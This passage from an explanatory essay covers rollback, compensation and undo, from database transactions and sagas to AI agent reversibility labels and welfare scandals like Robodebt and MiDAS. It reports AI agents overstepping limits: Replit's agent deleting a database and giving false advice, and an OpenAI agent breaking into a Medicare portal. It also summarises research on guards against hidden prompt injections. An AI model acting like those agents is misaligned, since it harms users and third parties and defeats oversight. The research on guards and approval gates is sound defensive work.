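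A backup kept with the original is useful after a bad edit, but deleting the original may delete the backup too. At least one copy should therefore be stored where the account running the software can't delete it. Somebody should also practise restoring it, because a listed backup may not work. The PocketOS case suggests that backups may also still exist when they aren't listed.

### How restoring can destroy evidence

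Investigators often most want to see the state that engineers are most eager to erase. If a benefits agency overwrites its current database with an earlier backup, it may lose the only record of whose payments the faulty software cancelled, and so not know whom to apologise to.

Replit's rollback had an unusual form of this problem because, according to documentation quoted by The Stack, it also reversed "AI conversation context". Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* still describes conversations with the agent as returning to the chosen point. Restoring a deleted database could therefore hide the conversation in which the agent deleted it and gave false advice. The record may survive, because Replit also lets users return to later checkpoints, but new work after the rollback puts those checkpoints on a separate branch of the history. Lemkin had posted on X about the agent's behaviour as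 it happened, which kept a record outside Replit's control.

Railway's method is better for investigators. When a customer restores a backup, Railway puts the restored data on a new volume and disconnects the old one but keeps it. The customer can review the change before it takes effect. CrowdStrike similarly advised cloud customers to copy the affected disk before deleting the bad file, though its stated reason was to guard against mistakes during the repair.

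Copying takes time, and people may be harmed while they wait. Knight could hardly have copied eight servers while losing $10 million a minute. But a system can be stopped before it is restored, and most of the urgency is in stopping it. Once the benefits agency has switched off automatic cancellations, spending an hour copying the database does fairly little harm. If a hospital needs its records system back immediately, engineers may be able to start a clean version on other machines and leave the faulty ones untouched. Otherwise they may have to accept losing some evidence, and should at least send the logs elsewhere first.

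### How restoring can bring back old flaws

Restoring an old version of software removes every repair that engineers have made since. Suppose the agency's February version let anyone view a claimant's file by changing a number in a web address, and programmers fixed this in March. If a payment fault appears in April, restoring the February version may correct the payments, but it would also expose every claimant's file again. Attackers may find the flaw more easily than before, because they can learn from the March repair where to look.

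Restoring data can do similar damage. If the agency cancelled a stolen password on Tuesday, restoring Monday's copy of the database will make the password valid again and reopen the account of any employee who left on Tuesday.

Before putting an old version back into service, programmers usually add the later security fixes to it, which is called backporting. CrowdStrike had to do something similar. The missing check that allowed the crash was in every Windows version of its sensor from 7.11 onwards, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind the newest, so the company added the fix to all of them. It found, and outside reviewers agreed, that attackers couldn't exploit this particular bug. Backporting creates a combination of code that may never have run before, so the "known good" version needs testing again.

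### What a successful rollback proves

A successful rollback shows only that, on that occasion, the organisation had kept a usable earlier version, had the access to restore it and could do so within a certain time. Railway's recovery of PocketOS's data doesn't show that PocketOS could have recovered the data without Railway's help.

A successful rollback gives little information about what caused the failure. If wrong cancellations stop when the agency returns to Friday's version, something that changed between the versions probably contributed, but the new release may have contained hundreds of changes. CrowdStrike's replacement file stopped new crashes within 78 minutes but left the sensor's underlying bug in place, and finding and fixing it took separate work over the following weeks. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, was still promising a postmortem "to determine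 exactly what happened" after Lemkin had his data back.

Restoring an earlier state also does not settle whether anyone behaved acceptably. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" even though the data had survived. The SEC requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks of their access to the market, and it found that Knight had been breaking this rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the accident. A perfect rollback in the first minute would have saved Knight most of its money, but its controls would still have been inadequate.

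The SEC also examined how Knight had responded to an earlier incident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not look more broadly at what else could send wrong orders. After the 2012 losses, it paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

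Being able to roll back can count against an organisation. An agency that has shown it can restore its software in an hour will find it harder to explain why it let wrong cancellations continue for a month.

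## Undoing a system's actions

Restoring an agency's software and database doesn't recall letters claimants have opened or reverse instructions a bank has carried out. These are external effects, meaning consequences outside the state the system controls. The options for correcting a mistaken action depend largely on whether somebody else has already seen it or acted on it.

### Cancelling a database transaction

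A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. To move £100 from a savings account to a current account, a bank's database has to lower one balance and raise the other. Before each change, it writes the old balance to a log. If the computer crashes between the two changes, the database finds the unfinished transaction when it restarts and puts the old balances back. Once both changes are done, the database commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent.

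Cancelling a transaction works because no other transaction has used its unfinished figures. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain what happens when one has. Suppose a second transaction reads the lowered savings balance and charges a fee because the balance is below the minimum. To cancel the transfer, the database would also have to cancel the fee, then anything that relied on the fee, and so on. Most databases avoid this by hiding a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits. After that, they treat the transaction as irreversible.

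This leaves no way to cancel a transaction that ran correctly but that someone later finds should never have happened. The unlawful Australian cancellations were like this, since the software did what its rule required.

### Output that nobody can take back

Large systems consist of many programs that send each other messages. Each program regularly saves its state as a checkpoint, from which it can restart after a crash. Suppose a benefits agency's decision program sends its payment program an instruction to stop a claimant's money, then crashes and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before sending the instruction. The payment program now holds an instruction that the decision program has no record of sending. To make their records agree, the payment program has to return to a checkpoint it saved before receiving the instruction, which may force other programs back in turn. In the worst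 case, this domino effect returns every program to its initial state. Engineers can prevent it by having the programs coordinate their checkpoints.

People and physical objects can't be restored from a checkpoint. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. Before releasing any output, a system must therefore ensure that it can recover the state that produced it, despite any later failure. Researchers call this the output commit problem, and Strom and Yemini worked on it in 1985.

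Suppose a customer with £500 in her account asks a cash machine for £100. If the machine pays first and the bank's computer crashes before saving the withdrawal, the computer will restart with a balance of £500 even though the customer has the £100. The bank therefore has to save the withdrawal on a disk that will survive a crash before it releases the money. If the computer crashes between these two steps, staff can see from the record that a withdrawal was due and check whether the machine paid it.

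A system can protect its state by saving a full checkpoint before every output, but this is slow. It can instead log every unpredictable event since the last checkpoint, as accountable virtual machines do, so that the program can repeat its work exactly. The output still has to wait until the log is safely on disk. The system should also save each request before processing it, because a customer may not enter the same request again after a crash.

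These methods ensure that a system keeps a record of what it has done, but they don't help with actions that were wrong in the first place. If a cash machine pays a thief, for example, the bank will only have a reliable record of the payment. The methods in the survey also assume that a faulty program stops, rather than continuing to run and giving wrong answers.

### Compensating for a half-finished trip

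When a system can't erase an action, it may be able to offset it with a new one, such as a refund. Computer scientists call this compensation, even when no money is involved.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed using compensation to break up transactions that last for hours or days. Their aim was mainly to make databases faster. A long transaction usually locks the data it uses until it finishes, and everyone else has to wait. They suggested splitting it into a series of short transactions, each of which commits immediately, and writing a compensating transaction for each one. They called the whole series a saga. If the short transactions are T₁ to Tₙ and their compensating transactions are C₁, C₂ and so on, the system guarantees that one of two things will happen:

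- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ (everything succeeds)
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁ (the saga stops after step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order)

A trip booking is a common example. A travel company can't easily book a whole trip in one ordinary transaction because, as *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* explains, the trip's parts are spread across several databases. Suppose the company books a flight and a hotel and charges the traveller's card, but the airline then rejects its request to issue the ticket. The company's software refunds the card and cancels the hotel and the flight.

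| Completed step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | Cancel the booking | A £30 cancellation fee; another customer whom the airline turned away while the flight was full |
| Book the hotel | Cancel the booking | A confirmation e-mail; the traveller's address on the hotel's mailing list |
| Charge the card | Refund £420 | Several days without the money |

The saga has ended as its designers intended, but the traveller has no trip and somebody has to pay £30. Nothing in the database determines whether that should be the traveller or the company. Korth and colleagues make the same point about a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop may give a refund or store credit, and may or may not cancel the order it placed to restock the shelf. Someone has to choose a policy before a programmer can write the compensating transaction.

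A compensating transaction also can't just restore the old data. Suppose the flight had 40 bookings before the traveller booked, and three other people have booked since, making 44. Resetting the number to 40 would erase those three people's bookings. Garcia-Molina and Salem's solution is to subtract one from the current number, giving 43.

Subtracting gives the right answer only if the later transactions would have done the same thing anyway. Korth and colleagues test this by comparing the result of compensation with what would have happened if the original transaction had never run. Suppose a bank mistakenly adds £500 to an account holding £1,000 and later takes it back. What the customer ends up with depends on what happened in between:

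| Event before the correction | Balance after the correction | Balance if there had been no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Customer withdraws £200 | 1,000 + 500 − 200 − 500 = £800 | 1,000 − 200 = £800 |
| Bank adds 2% interest | (1,000 + 500) × 1.02 − 500 = £1,030 | 1,000 × 1.02 = £1,020 |

The withdrawal is the same size whatever the balance, so the order of the additions and subtractions doesn't matter. But the interest depends on the balance, so £10 of the mistake remains after the correction. A mistaken benefit decision can spread in the same way if other programs use that decision to calculate something else, such as help with rent.

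A compensating program can also fail if it contains a bug or needs a file that no longer exists, and running it again will probably produce the same error. The system then can't finish the saga or cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest supplying a second version of the program that does the job differently, or having a programmer repair the original by hand, which they admit isn't elegant. Korth and colleagues don't allow a system to abandon a compensating transaction once it has decided to run one.

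Version histories are important here. A database can cancel an ordinary transaction using only the old values in its log, but it can't compensate for a saga without the compensating programs. If a travel company rewrites its booking software and throws away the old cancellation code, it may be unable to undo trips that were half-booked at the time.

### Rewind, repair and replay

When a faulty program has been running for days, restoring an old backup loses everything that people have done since, and compensating for each mistake separately may take a long time. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail system that tries to avoid both problems. Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter badly and it starts throwing away genuine messages. The administrator can then:

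1. **Rewind** the whole server, including its operating system and everyone's mail, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. **Repair** it, in this case by correcting the filter.
3. **Replay** everything that users and outside senders have asked the server to do since the snapshot.

The replay delivers the lost messages because the system records what people asked for, not what the faulty server did in response. A separate program between the server and its users logs each request, such as "delete the message with this identifier". If it had logged changes to the disk instead, replaying them would also have reproduced the damage.

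A repaired server will often produce different results from the ones people first saw, usually because the repair was meant to change them. This causes difficulty when somebody has already read the affected messages. The system keeps a hash of what it showed each user and compares it with what the replay produces. If a message has changed or disappeared, it puts a note in the user's mailbox with an apology and an explanation.

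The user may also have acted on what she read. If she deleted a message because of its contents, and the repair changes those contents, she might now want to keep it. The general design allows the system to cancel such a deletion and leave the decision to her. For a sender who has received a final notice that a message couldn't be delivered, it does the opposite and leaves the message undelivered, because the sender may already have found another way to get in touch. (The system normally holds back this final notice for about four hours, so that administrators have time to fix a mistake.)

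Brown and Patterson tested the system with half an hour of peak traffic from 10,000 simulated users. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mainly because they had to work around the limits of their storage equipment. The equipment's own restore function took about eight seconds. The replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so half an hour of requests took roughly 23 minutes. During a rewind and replay, incoming mail waits and users can look at their mailboxes but not change them. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of logged requests. These are good results for a prototype, but the tests didn't include real administrators, and the system doesn't try to unsend messages that have already gone out over the internet.

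The same method could help the benefits agency whose new software cancelled the wrong payments between Monday and Wednesday. Engineers could rewind the system to Friday, correct the software and replay the changes of job and address that claimants had reported since. But some claimants would have reapplied after receiving a cancellation letter, and replaying their applications would give them a second claim alongside the restored one. The designers would need a rule for such cases. Although the software could identify who had received a letter, it couldn't identify who had borrowed money because of it.

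### Restarting an AI agent

An AI agent works from its context, the text that holds its instructions, its notes and the results of its actions. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish this context from the state of the world. Software can always return the context to an earlier point by cutting off the end of the text. The world is harder to restore. An agent may be able to delete a file it created, but it can only follow an e-mail with a correction, and it may have no way to reverse a settled payment. They conclude that an agent's ability to adapt when a user changes her mind depends on which actions it has already taken, and that a more capable model can't remove this limit. The distinction is useful, although their proof adds little because the conclusion follows almost directly from how they define the types of action.

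They also propose a rule for when the user changes her mind. The agent finds its earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and that it can't exactly reverse. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything it did from then on, and makes a new plan. In 1,008 test runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this gave results about as good as starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools were simulated, so the tests don't show whether real services, such as hotels, would accept the cancellations. The rule can also undo too much. If an agent booked the wrong flight and then a suitable hotel, it would cancel both.

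Restoring an agent's context without also reversing its effects on the outside world can make things worse. Suppose an agent is booking a £420 trip and has just charged the traveller's card when its computer crashes. The agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment. Nothing in its context shows that the traveller has paid, so it charges the card again.

Ordinary payment software can prevent duplicate payments by putting the same reference number on a repeated request, so the bank can ignore the repeat. An agent that writes the request from scratch may generate a new number, particularly since language models often don't reproduce their output exactly. The solution to the output commit problem works here too. Before sending a payment, the software around the agent should save the details and the reference number in a log that a restart doesn't rewind. After a crash, it should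 look in the log and check with the bank whether the payment went through before letting the agent continue. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions a similar system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what a restored agent may try again.

Even an agent's memory may be difficult to restore if it lasts from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related records, describes rollback as the rarest capability. Researchers have paid much more attention to helping agents store and find information than to helping them recover from storing something false. Suppose an agent at the benefits agency reads a faulty travel record and notes that a claimant has moved abroad. It later repeats this in a summary of her case, which a second agent copies.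 Deleting the original note leaves two false records behind, along with any decisions based on them. To find them all, the agency would need to have recorded where each piece of information came from. Zhai and colleagues' claim that software can always restore what an agent knows is therefore reasonable for a single conversation but too simple for agents with lasting memory.

Users need to know which effects a restore button won't undo. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, an interface that marks each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and warns before a rollback about effects it can't automatically offset. In a study, 37 people watched the same recorded work in TaskVM and in an ordinary chat interface. They felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more, though greater trust is helpful only if TaskVM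 marks actions correctly. The study didn't test whether people could repair more mistakes with TaskVM, because the agent's work was the same in both interfaces.

### Labelling actions before an agent takes them

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the software that supervises an agent six ways to interrupt it, including rolling back an action the agent has already taken. To rely on rollback, the supervising software has to know in advance which actions it can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs, have tried to record this for 536 tools that agents can use, such as functions for editing files, sending messages and making payments, and they sort the tools into five classes.

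| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Go ahead | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly as it was | Go ahead, then tell the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action can reach an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
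| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without permission | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible. These figures count listed tools rather than agents' actions, and an agent may use a few harmless tools far more often than the rest.

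R1 requires that someone saved the complete earlier state, that the agent has permission to write it back, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A message that an agent posts publicly and then deletes fails the last requirement, because people may have read it.

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, but only 75 of these ratings matched the draft. Another 67 were higher, meaning that Sufi considered the action harder to undo, and six were lower. The sample contained all 31 tools that the draft called restorable, but Sufi put only two tools in the whole sample in that class. Some of the disagreement was about which effects of an action should count. For example, if changing a calendar entry also notifies a colleague, one person may consider only the entry, while another may include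 the notification, which nobody can take back.

This check is weak evidence for or against the labels. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so even a high match rate would have been poor evidence that the labels were right. Read-only tools, which are probably the easiest to classify, also made up a much smaller share of the sample than of the full list, so the match rate for all 536 tools could be quite different from 51%.

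Software developers can already attach simple hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 of the tools and translated them into their own classes. The result differed from the draft label for 118 tools, and for 61 of these the difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask permission. No hint covers an action that someone can compensate for but not reverse, so a refundable booking ends up in the wrong class whichever hint its developer chooses.

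A single label for whether an action can be undone may not be enough, even when everyone agrees on the definitions. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved text into web pages, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box when they reopened the tab, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored unsaved text from an editor with formatting. Whether an agent can safely close a tab therefore depends on the browser, the page and what the user has typed.

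### When undoing erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens if somebody else changes a file after the agent does. In each test, an agent edited a text file and software then tried to undo the edit in one of three ways. The simplest method replaced the whole file with a copy saved beforehand. A more cautious method did this only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to work out who had changed what.

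| Later change by someone else | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erases the other person's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Undoes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the other person's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

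Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, even when doing so destroyed a colleague's paragraph. A test that checked only for the original text would have counted every restore as a complete success.

The same thing happened in a database when an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the new row. When the agent had changed a value in an existing table, a safer method was to restore the old value only if the agent's value was still there. If an agent had changed a claimant's rent from £600 to £650 and an official had then corrected it to £700, this method would leave the £700 in place.

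The usual way to undo a Git commit is to step back one commit from the newest. In the tests, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, so this removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, but anyone who assumed the undo had worked would have wrongly believed that the agent's commit was gone and the colleague's was still in the history.

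These tests show that an organisation can't judge an undo only by whether it restores the starting state, but also has to check what has happened since. They don't show how often such accidents happen, because Waghmare and Sufi chose cases they expected to be revealing and made the changes one after another.

### Do the labels save people from approving everything?

If actions are labelled, people could let agents make harmless changes freely and approve only the risky ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs from two existing collections, all with the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They worked out when their software, called a "guard", would have asked for permission, and compared the guard with a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

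In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have produced 1,904 requests to users and the simple rule 1,895, so the labels didn't reduce the number of requests. Either way, users would have had to answer about 1.6 requests per run, and only about 120 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without one.

The guard did better in runs where someone had hidden malicious instructions in the material the agent was reading. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and the researchers could link it to a particular action. The guard would have asked about that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases came from treating a web visit as a possible leak, since an agent can include private data in the address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard also caught only 18. The improvement therefore came from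 stricter treatment of web visits, not from identifying which changes an agent could undo.

They also tried letting the agent add text to private files without asking, provided that the software had saved a copy first. This removed only one permission request from the runs without an attack. The recordings contained only 59 additions to files, 15 of which met the conditions. The recorded agents mostly did other things, and an agent that mainly edits private documents might benefit much more.

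## Harms that remain after a decision is reversed

An agency that cancels a wrong decision and returns the money may still leave the claimant worse off than if it had never acted. Putting things right can involve four kinds of repair:

- correcting the record, so that no file still contains the false finding;
- restoring the person's position, for example by returning money or a job;
- compensating for a loss that nobody can return, such as the interest on an emergency loan;
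- acknowledging a wrong, which means admitting that the agency mistreated the person.

The case of Grant Bauserman shows that reversing a decision and returning the money may not remedy all the harm. Bauserman received unemployment benefits in Michigan until March 2014. That December, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency decided that he had been ineligible and had deliberately misled it, and demanded $19,910. He appealed in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it declared its decisions "null and void", and it later returned everything it had taken. Bauserman had already sued. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that people in his position could seek damages for losing their property without a fair process, even though they had got it back.

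Correcting the record may also come too late to restore someone's position. The agency charged another claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016 and listed the debt. The agency overturned its fraud finding the following February, about three weeks after the bankruptcy had ended in the discharge of her debts. The finding was gone, but she had still been bankrupt. (The court record doesn't establish how far the penalty was to blame.)

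An agency can refund money as a gesture of goodwill but leave the word "fraud" in a file that other departments can read. Compensation can also come without acknowledgement, as when Australia's government settled a lawsuit in 2021 without admitting liability. Acknowledgement can come before compensation, as when the Dutch government resigned over its childcare benefits scandal in January 2021 while most of the parents were still waiting for their money. When the UK Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions, it cleared people's names but couldn't return the years they had lived with those convictions.

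### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to make fraud findings. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked.

MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer didn't say what someone had earned in each week, the program divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The program would credit her with $400 in every week, so it would look as if she had hidden earnings in all eight weeks of her claim. The agency's file on one claimant, Khadija Cole, listed earnings of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

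The program then sent people a questionnaire asking why they believed they had been entitled to benefits. MiDAS classified a case as intentional fraud if the person chose the answer "I needed the money", even if she also answered that she hadn't meant to give false information. It did the same if the person failed to reply within 10 or 14 days. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, and if people didn't pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

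Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed six years of claims, so it often sent the questionnaire to people who had stopped receiving benefits and moved. When letters came back as undeliverable, it kept using the same address. People who had chosen e-mail got a message that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a review covering 49,910 people. Of the 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed, the computer had resolved 40,195, and reviewers reversed 85% of those findings. Investigators had been involved in the other 22,589, and reviewers reversed 44%. In total, reviewers reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The more familiar figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had overturned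 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Associated Press, 2017).

These error rates are for accusations of fraud, not for overpayments. The Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72% of the reversals in one large group of cases were due to averaged wages. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have been overpaid, but the agency had no good evidence of it.

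A 44% reversal rate is remarkably bad for cases that a person had handled. This is probably because staff used the same decision trees as the computer, so they too would have found fraud when someone didn't reply. A contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". The main fault was therefore the policy of treating silence as proof of intent, which the software applied to more people and without the staff's reluctance.

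Correction took more than ten years. The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and finished its review two years later, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a judge approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The claimants' lawyer said all of them would get back more than they had lost. But these claimants were a small minority of the people whose findings the state had reversed.

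Prosecutors had also brought criminal cases based on the agency's findings. In July 2017 the state was dropping charges and arrest warrants against 186 people (WKAR, 2017). The Michigan Attorney General (2023) said that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced".

### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a much larger scale, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Between July 2015 and November 2019, its Department of Human Services took people's incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over fortnights and compared the results with the incomes they had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why, the department demanded money.

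The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). No single error rate describes these debts. A debt based on averaged income was legally invalid unless other evidence showed that the person had earned a steady income. But when officials properly recalculated some of the debts, they found that people had owed at least as much as the government had taken.

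The decisive failures here were also human, and they came before anyone received a letter. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the findings of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging income might not fit the legislation. The minister agreed to a plan that included working on a change in the law. The proposal that then went to Cabinet omitted averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Tribunals later rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government continued to use it.

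The useful records in the Robodebt litigation were memos and legal advice, which even a perfect log of the software would not have contained. In 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds. He had seen little evidence that ministers or officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and he remarked that a blunder is usually a likelier explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared. The government settled again, for up to A$548.5 million more, so no court has ruled on that claim.

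The second settlement, which Justice Beach approved in June 2026, shows how difficult it is to put a price on this kind of harm. People whose money the government wrongly took can receive A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who received a demand but never paid can receive A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. The first settlement gave them nothing because they had no recorded financial loss. Anyone can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The administrators expect to make the last payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

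Some people died after receiving these demands. The new settlement covers those who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if the debt had contributed to that death. Justice Beach said of the suffering that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate". *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, describes how people also became less willing to deal with government services at all, a loss that is harder to see.

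The Royal Commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and suggested raising welfare payments instead, according to SBS. One welfare group replied that this was no substitute, which seems right, since higher payments help future claimants and do nothing for someone who left the benefit system years ago. The affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026), while the budget package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

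### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, a computer model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those that scored highest. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

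The model influenced whom officials examined, but the financial ruin came from a rule that people had made. If parents couldn't account for even a small part of their childcare costs, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The Netherlands' highest court for such disputes accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*.

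Nobody has established an overall error rate, partly because victims have had to come forward and apply. An early estimate was about 26,000 affected parents, and by 2025 the government had recognised around 40,000. It promised each of them at least €30,000, with more for those who could show larger losses, but assessing those losses has taken years.

Dutch authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2021. Compensation cannot restore the time these children spent away from their parents. It is less certain that the benefit demands caused the removals. The national statistics office later compared these families with similar ones and found no clear sign that the demands had made removals more likely.

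| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer did | Averaged wages and treated silence as fraud | Averaged income to calculate debts | Scored applications for risk |
| What people did | Set the rule, and followed it in cases they handled | Approved the scheme despite legal warnings | Examined high scorers and demanded full repayment |
| People affected | 49,910 in the state's review | About 433,000 | Around 40,000 recognised by 2025 |
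| Findings that failed | 85% of the computer's, 44% of those involving staff | Debts based only on averaging | No overall rate |
| First decisions to last payments | Just over 10 years | 13 years, if the timetable holds | Unfinished in 2025 |

Restoring an earlier version of the software would have stopped new cases in Michigan and Australia. It would have helped less in the Netherlands, where officials could still have applied the repayment rule to parents they had selected by hand.

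### The Medicare portal

A reversal can at least return money to its owner, but revoking someone's access to information doesn't make them forget what they have already learned.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked one of its AI agents to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance.)

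The Australian government says an OpenAI agent reached non-public as well as public files on a Medicare portal that exists to publish statistics, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or passwords. The government had also found no evidence of access to personal records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Information Age reported in November, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

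Services Australia can repair the flaw and change any setting whose secrecy mattered, so most of what the agent saw will lose its value. A stolen password would also lose its value once changed, but a patient cannot change a diagnosis. OpenAI could delete its copies of the diagnosis, but the patient would have to trust that it had found them all.

The slow warning was arguably the worse failure. The breach was on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. The company didn't write to Services Australia until 10 September, and then used an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. For nearly 12 weeks after the breach, anyone else who discovered the flaw might have used it. If the agent had taken personal records, the people concerned would have spent those weeks unable to protect themselves.

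### Acting before the harm occurs

Repairing harm afterwards is slow and incomplete, so it often makes sense to delay an action until somebody has had a chance to object.

An agency can delay a payment or deduction for a fixed time after deciding on it. It can also give notice before imposing a penalty, as HMRC now does before suspending Child Benefit. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have ample opportunity to challenge a debt before collection starts, and that collection stop while they dispute it, unless the law expressly says otherwise. An agency can also limit how many decisions a new system makes each day. If each mistake could cost someone £20,000, a limit of 50 decisions a day caps losses at £1 million a day, even if every decision is wrong.

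Finally, developers can have a person approve any step that nobody can undo. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a cleaning company whose AI agent updates records of completed jobs and might overwrite a good record. A second agent now puts new records in a temporary store, where an employee can reject them.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on a simple calculation. Suppose 0.5% of a system's decisions are wrong, each wrong one causes an unrecoverable loss of £20,000, and waiting a day gives people a 60% chance of catching the mistake:

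- expected loss per decision without the delay: 0.005 × £20,000 = £100
- expected saving from the delay: 0.6 × £100 = £60

In 1,000 decisions there will be about five mistakes, and the delay will catch three of them. The delay is worth having if it costs less than £60 per decision, counting staff time and the harm to everyone who has to wait.

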